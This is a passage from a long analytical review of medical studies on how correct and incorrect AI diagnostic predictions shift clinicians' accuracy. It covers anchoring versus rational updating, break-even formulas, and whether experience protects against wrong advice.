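Agarwal and colleagues recommended the same division in an earlier version of their paper, from June 2023. That version had 180 radiologists, and the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. The latest version, which they posted in November 2025, has the larger sample and the 78% figure. It is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which doesn't peer-review its working papers. According to RSNA (2025), co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued in the journal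 *Radiology* for a clear separation between the AI's role and the radiologist's.

### Whether the shift is a bias

Researchers often describe a clinician's shift toward an AI's prediction as anchoring. We can use the Bayesian benchmark to judge when that label is fair. A number that carries no information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any shift toward it is an error.

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) came close to testing how a prediction affects doctors' own estimates in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*. They mailed a written case to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. One group of doctors first said whether the probability of an embolism was above or below 1%, and the other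 group said whether it was above or below 90%. The doctors then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% in the first group and 53% in the second. Telling some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers did not reduce the effect.

A gap of 30 points is hard to justify, even though a doctor might have suspected that the researcher had a reason to ask about 90%, since nobody told her that the number was arbitrary.

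However, the two groups did not differ in how aggressively they planned to treat the patient. Most doctors chose only to order a test, which is sensible whether the chance of an embolism is 23% or 53%. The anchor may have changed their estimates without moving many of them past the point where they would have acted differently.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling it anchoring when people follow an AI. His example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases supported this. But the researchers had trained the AI without three useful facts about each student, such as hours of study, and its accuracy in the main task was about 60%. On the cases the AI got wrong, workers who had it did worse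 than workers who didn't, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring.

Collins replies that the workers had good reason to believe the AI. To avoid being misled when it was wrong, they would have had to ignore it and lose its help when it was right. In that experiment, whatever made workers follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones. He thinks the more common problem is that people adjust their judgments too little in response to good advice.

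A mistake made after wrong advice doesn't prove bias. The low weight radiologists gave to CheXpert fits Collins's view that people tend to adjust their judgments too little. But when CheXpert's predictions were uncertain, the radiologists adjusted in the wrong direction, which his view doesn't explain, and giving the AI more weight would have made the error worse.

His argument also covers only how people weigh a prediction. A radiologist can give the AI's prediction the right weight and still show automation bias if she skims the parts of the image that the AI left unmarked.

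### AI alone or clinician with AI

If clinicians waste much of what a good system offers, it might be better to use the system alone. The most cited evidence for this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. According to Collins's summary, it pooled 370 results from 106 studies and found that, except on creative tasks, people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This test is demanding, because a doctor who improves from 75% to 85% with the help of a system that scores 90% alone would fail it, even though her patients are better off than before.

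Studies since then have differed on whether doctors using a language model do as well as the model alone. In the GPT-4 trial described in the first section, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had access to it. Some of the same researchers later ran a trial on choosing the next step in a patient's care rather than making a diagnosis, for example whether to biopsy a mass in the lung at once or take more images first. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that 46 doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, which beat 46 doctors who had only internet search and medical references. The trial used five written cases, so it could have missed a modest difference between the chatbot alone and the doctors using it, but a gap as large as the one in the earlier trial seems unlikely.

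"Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, takes the argument much further. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla wrote it (Wachter 2026, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). Emanuel is a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist.

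Some commentators claim that generative AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together. If so, a doctor who supervises the AI to catch its errors will, on balance, add errors. Medical Economics quotes them as saying that care that combines the two is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI's advantage to grow as it improves and doctors who depend on it lose skill. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), they think AI will probably be ready to do some of this work, and maybe much of it, on its own by 2030.

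The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians have to stay in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He told *Wired* that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradict its conclusion, according to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which relays the *Wired* report in Chinese. He also pointed to research from February 2026 in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

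Whyte's point that medicine involves much more than diagnosis doesn't rebut the JAMA essay, because doctors may still make diagnoses worse when they overrule an AI. His point about the evidence is stronger. In a written case, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined him and picked out the facts that matter, so a system that does well on written cases may do badly with a frightened person who leaves out the important symptom. Wachter, himself a physician, expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases too, but he complains that the essay gives too little attention to the other things patients want from a doctor. Both sides have interests at stake. The AMA represents the doctors whom AI would replace. Prasad finds the essay's central claim plausible, but acknowledges in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that the essay's authors profit from AI companies.

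The radiology experiment bears on the essay's second step, which depends heavily on the word "consistently". CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists overall, but unaided radiologists did better than CheXpert on the X-rays it was unsure about. A system can be more accurate than doctors on average but less accurate for a group of patients identifiable in advance, and sending those patients to a doctor then gives better results than using the AI alone. The same experiment is hard to reconcile with the AMA's position, because when CheXpert was confident that an X-ray was clear of a finding, adding a radiologist made the result less accurate. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better classifier might leave fewer cases in which an unaided radiologist does better. Finding those cases would still require testing radiologists without the AI, which becomes harder once everyone uses it.

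## What correct and incorrect predictions do to accuracy

Wrong computer output misled clinicians long before today's AI systems. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues found that doctors in training were more likely to agree with a wrong computer reading of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) when they were shown it. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that people reading mammograms missed more cancers when the software had failed to mark them. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites another electrocardiogram study, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's false reports of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and gave unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

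Newer experiments also measure how much correct predictions improve clinicians' accuracy. Whether a system helps overall depends on the size of that gain, the size of the loss from incorrect predictions, and how often each occurs.

### A standard model and a biased one

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured both effects in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Between April 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The survey contained nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition of the man in the earlier examples. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was to be the underlying cause.

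Two vignettes came without AI, to measure each clinician's baseline accuracy. Six came with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one, which errs in a consistent direction for a recognizable group of patients. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The ninth vignette came with a colleague's opinion instead.

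Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. The other 231 saw the predictions alone. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model, since a doctor who saw that the model had based its diagnosis of pneumonia on something outside the lungs might ignore the diagnosis.

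Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy to about 62% in clinicians who saw no explanations and about 64% in those who did. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations could therefore have made the harm slightly worse or removed more than half of it. The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless, but it does make it unlikely that they remove nearly all of the harm.

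According to The Hospitalist, the researchers calculated accuracy by dividing the number of correct diagnoses by the total number of assessments, with three assessments per patient. If a patient had only pneumonia, a clinician who recognized it and ruled out COPD but also diagnosed heart failure would be right on two of the three. The 73% baseline therefore doesn't mean that clinicians got all three right for 73 of every 100 patients. Someone who answered yes or no at random would get about half the assessments right.

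The comparison with baseline is also weaker than the comparison between the two groups of clinicians. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, but all of them answered the two baseline vignettes without AI and then different vignettes with it. Practice, tiredness or differences between the patients could have contributed to the changes from baseline. These factors are unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the standard and biased models, since clinicians saw both in the same part of the survey.

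### When gains outweigh losses

Suppose a good output raises a clinician's accuracy by g points, a bad output lowers it by h points, and a share p of all outputs are good. The average change in accuracy is then

p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive only if

p > h / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If g and h are equal, more than half of the outputs must be good. If a bad output hurts three times as much as a good one helps, more than three quarters must be good.

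Among clinicians who saw predictions without explanations, standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3, so one biased prediction cancelled the gain from about four standard ones. To break even, 11.3/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 80%, of the predictions would have to be standard. Among clinicians who also saw explanations, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss was 9.1, which lowers the break-even share to 9.1/(4.4 + 9.1), or 67%.

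The gain and the loss have to come from the same group of clinicians, but summaries of the study often combine figures from different groups. For example, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) quotes the gain of 4.4 and the loss of 11.3 together. These are the largest gain and the largest loss in the study, and no group had both. Together they would give a break-even point of 72%, which is too low for the clinicians without explanations and too high for those with them.

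The estimates are rough. If we keep the loss at 11.3 points and vary the gain across its confidence interval, from 0.5 to 5.2 points, the break-even point for clinicians who saw no explanations ranges from 96% down to 68%. Uncertainty about the loss widens the range further.

The 80% is the share of patients for whom an AI system has to perform like Jabbour and colleagues' standard model rather than their biased one. This is different from being right 80% of the time, because the standard model also makes mistakes. The 2.9-point gain is therefore an average over its right and wrong predictions. A right prediction on its own probably adds more, which would lower the accuracy a system needs.

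A system can also pass the break-even point and still consistently harm one group of patients. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one for patients under 80 and like the biased one for patients 80 or over, who make up a tenth of all patients. If it gave predictions without explanations, average accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3, or about 1.5 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the model works, even though diagnoses for its oldest patients would be about 11 points less accurate than without the model.

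The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. If the mistakes caused by incorrect predictions are twice as harmful as those prevented by correct ones, h must be doubled. The break-even point for clinicians without explanations then rises from 80% to 89%.

### Why the loss is often larger than the gain

When a clinician is usually right without AI, incorrect predictions can lower her accuracy more than correct ones can raise it. If she is right in 73% of cases without AI, correct predictions can help her only in the other 27%, while incorrect predictions can mislead her in up to 73%.

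Suppose she can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones and, when she disagrees with the AI, switches to its answer a fraction s of the time. A correct prediction then adds 27 × s points on average and an incorrect one removes 73 × s. The break-even point is

73s / (27s + 73s) = 73%

which is her own accuracy. If she can't tell which predictions are correct, she benefits only from a system that is right more often than she is. If she is better at resisting incorrect predictions than correct ones, a less accurate system can still help her.

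The fraction s cancels out, so how often she follows the AI doesn't affect the break-even point. To lower that point, she would have to become more selective about which predictions she follows.

This calculation assumes that she is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. That is often false with a real system, because an illness that is hard for the AI to recognize may also be hard for her to recognize.

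### Flawed advice from a language model

To calculate a break-even point, researchers need to know how accurate clinicians would be without AI. Some experiments compare only correct advice with incorrect advice. The difference in accuracy between those two conditions is the gain from correct advice plus the loss from incorrect advice (g + h), and it can be large even if most of it is gain.

The clearest example is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult conventional medical references and recommendations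 from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group got GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, and the other got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

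| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, including the three in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed recommendations in the other three lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37 points. But physicians who spotted an error may then have stopped trusting the good recommendations too, in which case part of the loss came from underreliance.

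The effect on participants who read a flawed recommendation may be even larger, because the published comparison also includes those who never consulted GPT-4o. Consulting it was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

But the 37 points compare flawed advice with correct advice, and the trial had no group without AI. It therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flawed advice lowering accuracy and how much came from correct advice raising it. If correct advice adds 10 points and flawed advice removes 27, the AI must be right 73% of the time to break even. If correct advice adds 27 and flawed advice removes 10, it must be right only 27% of the time. The trial's result would be the same in both cases, but using a system that is right half the time would lower a hospital's accuracy in the first case and raise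 it in the second.

The trial is also small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50 participants, while the article reports 44. But the confidence intervals are well away from zero, and the physicians had recently spent 20 hours learning to be critical of such systems. There was no untrained group either, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without the course.

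### Wounds and autism

In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. Participants first judged photographs without AI, to measure how well they did alone, and then judged photographs that came with a correct or incorrect AI recommendation.

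The researchers analysed 1,338 decisions and found that the odds of a correct decision were 10 times higher when the recommendation was correct (an odds ratio of 10). They describe participants as "ten times more likely" to decide correctly, which is a common misreading of odds. If participants were right half the time when the recommendation was wrong, their odds would be 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 1, or 91% accuracy. That is a very large effect, but less than a doubling of accuracy. The odds ratio for participants who had done well in the first part, without AI, was only 2.4, so whether the recommendation was right mattered more than how good the participant was.

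*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier report, apparently on the same experiment. It analysed data from 210 participants recruited through German hospitals and nursing courses. Each participant saw six photographs without AI and six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers told participants they would see recommendations but not that some might be incorrect.

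Participants agreed with the incorrect recommendations about 39% of the time, counting "not sure" as half an agreement, though some would have made the same mistake without seeing them.

The 2026 article calls the overall effect of adding AI "equivocal" compared with baseline. If half the recommendations were wrong in that analysis too, the gain from a correct one must have roughly equaled the loss from an incorrect one, which puts the break-even accuracy near 50%. That estimate is crude, but it is much lower than the one from Jabbour's experiment. All participants worked without AI first, so practice may have raised their later scores and hidden some of the harm.

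Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines sentences that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians and medical trainees reviewed the records of four real children, two with the software's help and two without, and said whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation.

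| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Software on, suggestion correct | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Software on, suggestion incorrect | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |
| Software off | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |

Leroy and colleagues say that the drop from 62.5% to 40.0% is characteristic of automation bias. But the table also shows participants doing slightly worse with a correct suggestion than with none, which is hard to explain except by chance and differences between the children. The 40.0% is based on only ten decisions, too few to support a strong conclusion. One more correct decision would have raised it to 50%.

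Six of those ten decisions also concerned one child. The researchers had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis from the child's notes, but left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of six participants decided correctly with the software on, and three of six with it off. The four who were wrong with the software on followed either its suggestion or their own judgment, even though the notes stated the diagnosis. But the two conditions differed by only one correct decision, which is too little to show what effect the software had.

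Participants rated their confidence from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), averaging 1.31 when the software's suggestion was correct and 1.40 when it was incorrect. If a larger study finds the same, a clinician's confidence would not help identify the cases where the software had misled her. Participants were also more confident with the software on (1.33) than off (1.09). That difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .058), although it is described as significant in the preprint's discussion section.

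### An assistant that made its own mistakes

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and, while the doctor and patient are still talking, displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. They didn't plant any errors. The assistant runs on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, and retrieves material from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Its manufacturer, the Madrid company Medsys AI, employs one of the three authors.

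Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. GPT-4o also played the patients, following instructions for each case. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomly decided, for each consultation, whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions. Doctors could see them in 140 of the 260 consultations. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family doctors graded without knowing whether the doctor had had help.

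At least one of the submitted diagnoses was correct in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first diagnosis alone, the adjusted gain was 9.2 points and could have been due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). Bad advice is less likely to reduce accuracy when doctors can list three diagnoses than when only the first counts. A doctor can add the assistant's suggestion to her own, and a wrong suggestion then reduces accuracy only if it pushes a correct diagnosis off the list.

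The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes without its influence, which Kücking and colleagues couldn't do. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the assistant was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Misleading symptoms often lead doctors and GPT-4o to the same wrong diagnosis. Most of the agreement with visible mistakes would therefore probably have occurred anyway, and the adjusted difference of 17 points was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 36.8).

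Cusacovich and colleagues report counts from which a gain and a loss can be calculated, though they don't calculate them. When a doctor's first diagnosis and the assistant's were both correct, the two must nearly always have agreed. Subtracting these agreements from the total number of correct first diagnoses gives the number that doctors got right when the assistant was wrong.

| First diagnosis correct | Assistant visible | Assistant hidden | Difference |
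|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | +18 points |
| Assistant incorrect | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) | −18 points |

Correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as incorrect ones lowered it, so the break-even point is an assistant that is right about 50% of the time. This one was right in 162 of the 260 consultations (62%), so it helped overall. These are raw counts without the researchers' adjustments, and the bottom row depends on only 20 correct diagnoses, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 50%.

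The doctors were not especially good at spotting the assistant's mistakes. When it was wrong, seeing its suggestions cost them about 60% of the correct diagnoses they would have made without it (from 30% to 12%). When it was right, seeing them eliminated only about half of their errors (from 36% to 18%). Their overall accuracy still rose, because most of the assistant's mistakes were on cases the doctors would have got wrong anyway. On the cases the assistant got wrong, their accuracy could fall by at most 30 percentage points, compared with 64 if its mistakes had been on the other cases.

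The benefit may be smaller in a real clinic. The doctors weren't allowed to look anything up in either condition. With a reference, they might have found some of the same diagnoses without the assistant. Unlike real patients, simulated patients don't forget symptoms because of anxiety or pain. A patient played by GPT-4o may also be easier for GPT-4o to interpret than a real person. However, the researchers have published their data and code, and leaving out any one of the 13 doctors didn't change the main result much.

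Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 in the easiest quarter, but this pattern may come at least partly from how they sorted the cases. They defined a case as hard if unassisted doctors had done badly on it, then used those same unassisted answers as the comparison. The 40 cases had 120 unassisted consultations between them, or about three each. If three doctors happened to do badly on an ordinary case, it counted as hard, and the doctors with the assistant then looked better by comparison. Likewise, the assistant looked harmful on cases where the unassisted doctors were lucky. A doctor could plausibly gain most where she knows least, but the researchers acknowledge the problem and treat the result as a hypothesis.

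### What planted errors can measure

In Jabbour's experiment, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who got flawed advice, and half were wrong for all participants in the wound study. In a mammography experiment described by Sánchez, the supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that failed this often, so the average result of such an experiment is weak evidence of how a working system affects accuracy.

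Jabbour's figures show how much average accuracy depends on the share of predictions that come from a biased model. Compared with having no AI, clinicians who saw predictions without explanations were 11.3 points less accurate when the prediction came from the biased model and 2.9 points more accurate when it didn't. Half of the predictions came from the biased model, so these clinicians were on average about 4 points less accurate. If 5% had come from the biased model and the gain and loss per prediction had stayed the same, they would have been about 2 points more accurate (0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3).

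Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study in small experiments. If 22 physicians each diagnose six cases with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they will see about seven wrong recommendations in total. By planting three errors per physician, Qazi and colleagues got 66. Leroy and colleagues had only ten, which made their result less precise. Planting many errors lets researchers measure the harm from one error much more precisely, and anyone who knows a real system's error rate can then use that estimate in the break-even formula.

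This works only if planted errors do as much harm as natural ones, and they might do more. In the voice-assistant study, doctors without help were right in 64% of the cases that GPT-4o got right but only 30% of those it got wrong. If a researcher plants errors in cases that doctors usually diagnose correctly, the doctors' accuracy can fall much further than it could with a real system's errors.

There are also reasons to think wrong predictions might do less harm in a study than in practice. Qazi and colleagues intended a trained doctor to be able to identify their errors, while a real language model can make mistakes that even a specialist would struggle to spot. Clinicians who keep running into errors may also become wary. A doctor who has seen a system get 95 of her last 100 patients right has better grounds for trusting it than a participant who has just caught two mistakes in four cases,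 and she may check its next prediction less carefully.

The mammography researchers tried to create that kind of trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, but ten cases are a poor substitute for months of use. To find out how the error rate changes the harm each error does, researchers would have to give different groups of clinicians the same wrong predictions on the same patients and vary only the number of correct predictions in between.

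## Which clinicians shift most, and under what pressures

Some experiments find that experienced doctors are harder to mislead with a wrong prediction than beginners, while others find that experience makes little difference. People often assume that experience protects doctors because it gives them more knowledge to check the prediction against. The results conflict partly because a doctor who does badly after wrong advice may have changed her mind too easily, or may never have known the answer.

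### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence that experience protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions comes from the mammography experiment in the previous section. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 2 means a harmless finding and 5 means probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a purported AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

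In *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), the 11 inexperienced readers had read mammograms for at most two months, the 11 moderately experienced readers for about 13 months, and the five very experienced readers for about 11 years.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
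| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced mammogram readers and by 37 points among very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated the likelihood of cancer too high, which could send a healthy woman for a biopsy. But even readers with 11 years of practice got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

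Dratsch and colleagues describe the first 10 mammograms as a training set, but the run of correct suggestions may also have made the system look more reliable than it was. Suppose a reader began with no idea how good the system was and could tell that its first 10 suggestions were right. A standard rule for estimating a success rate from a short record is to add one to the successes and two to the trials, so she should then expect 11/12, or about 92%, of later suggestions to be right. In fact, 70% of the next 40 were right. Some apparent blind trust may therefore have been sound reasoning from a misleading sample, which is Collins's objection to calling such errors anchoring.

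Every reader started with a run of correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much that run mattered. A comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion among the first few mammograms would have shown its effect. Readers got faster as the experiment went on, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They may have been checking less or just getting used to the task.

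### Rating advice and following it

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice. The advice was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

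Participants first rated the quality of the advice. Radiologists rated it 0.53 points lower when they thought it came from an AI system. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Radiologists were also better at noticing bad advice. They rated it a full point lower than good advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower.

Yet the label had no detectable effect on the diagnoses of either group. Radiologists thought less of advice from an AI system than of advice from a colleague, but followed both about equally. A hospital could therefore survey its radiologists about a new AI tool, find them sceptical, and wrongly conclude that the tool had little influence on them. In contrast, participants in the study by Bruun and colleagues gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a clinician's.

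Inaccurate advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups. Gaube and colleagues report how many participants got both of their badly advised cases right and how many got both wrong. The rest must have got one right, so we can calculate each group's average accuracy on those cases. The first row of the table adds the reported gap between good and bad advice, which is 40.1 points for radiologists and 37.5 for the others. This assumes the article's percentages are percentage points, as they appear to be.

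| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with accurate advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct with inaccurate advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong on both badly advised cases | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both badly advised cases | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists did better than the other physicians with either kind of advice, but bad advice lowered both groups' scores by almost the same number of points.

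Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they got both cases with bad advice wrong, and "critical" if they got both right. With only two such cases per physician, these labels may mostly reflect luck. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both right and 25% would get both wrong, which is close to what happened. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 14% with both right and 39% with both wrong, also close to the real figures. Luck could explain why no recorded characteristic of the participants, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible.

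### Knowing less or switching more

Neither experiment asked participants to judge the same cases without advice, so neither can show directly whether the less experienced were easier to sway. The simple model of switching from the previous section gives a rough answer. If *a* is a clinician's accuracy alone and *s* is how often she switches to the advice when she disagrees with it, then

accuracy with correct advice = a + (1 − a) × s

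accuracy with wrong advice = a × (1 − s)

The difference in accuracy between the two equals the switching rate, *s*. Once we know *s*, we can work out *a* from the second line.

| | Implied accuracy alone | Implied switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 49% | 60% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 57% | 57% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 72% | 37% |
| Chest X-rays, internal and emergency physicians | 60% | 38% |
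| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 84% | 40% |

By these estimates, radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better than the other physicians because they knew more, and they were no harder to sway. The very experienced mammogram readers knew more and also switched less. The estimates are crude because they assume that clinicians can't tell good advice from bad and that the cases with bad advice were no harder than the rest. If radiologists were better at spotting bad advice, as their ratings suggest, these estimates would not show it.

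An experiment that did include unaided readings supports the idea that experience can reduce switching. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in brain scans, with and without AI. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups performed almost equally without the AI, so a difference in skill can't explain why the false alarms changed the ratings of only some groups. With only nine readers, though, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the pattern.

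Switching less isn't always better. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, the model implies that it changes a clinician's overall accuracy by

s × (p − a)

With a system that is right 80% of the time, the inexperienced mammogram readers would gain about 18 percentage points in accuracy and the very experienced readers about 3, even though wrong suggestions harm the inexperienced readers most. Researchers would therefore conclude that beginners should not have the system if they looked only at wrong suggestions, or that beginners need it most if they looked only at average accuracy.

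### When experience predicts little

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues tested whether they could predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Their data on 140 radiologists appear to come from an earlier stage of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings on a chest X-ray. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the reference standard, and how much that error fell when the radiologist saw the AI's prediction.

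The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less. Without it, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Across all findings, the AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. After a correction for random variation, the half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would gain more from years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience. But experience clearly didn't separate the radiologists who benefited from those who were harmed.

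Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much AI helped them, either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, they detected no relationship. When they measured both on the same patients, each extra point of unaided error went with an extra 0.36 points of improvement. But a radiologist who does badly on some X-rays by chance will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. The radiologists who were most accurate alone were mostly still the most accurate with AI.

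The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When the AI's predicted probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. For AI errors of the same size, predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this, because the cases where the AI's prediction was too high also differed from the others in how likely the finding was.

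Experience may matter much less here than it does for mammograms partly because the radiologists made little use of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' estimates moved only about 18% closer to the AI's. If *s* in the formula above is around 0.18, two radiologists whose unaided accuracy differs by 10 points would differ by less than 2 points in what they gain.

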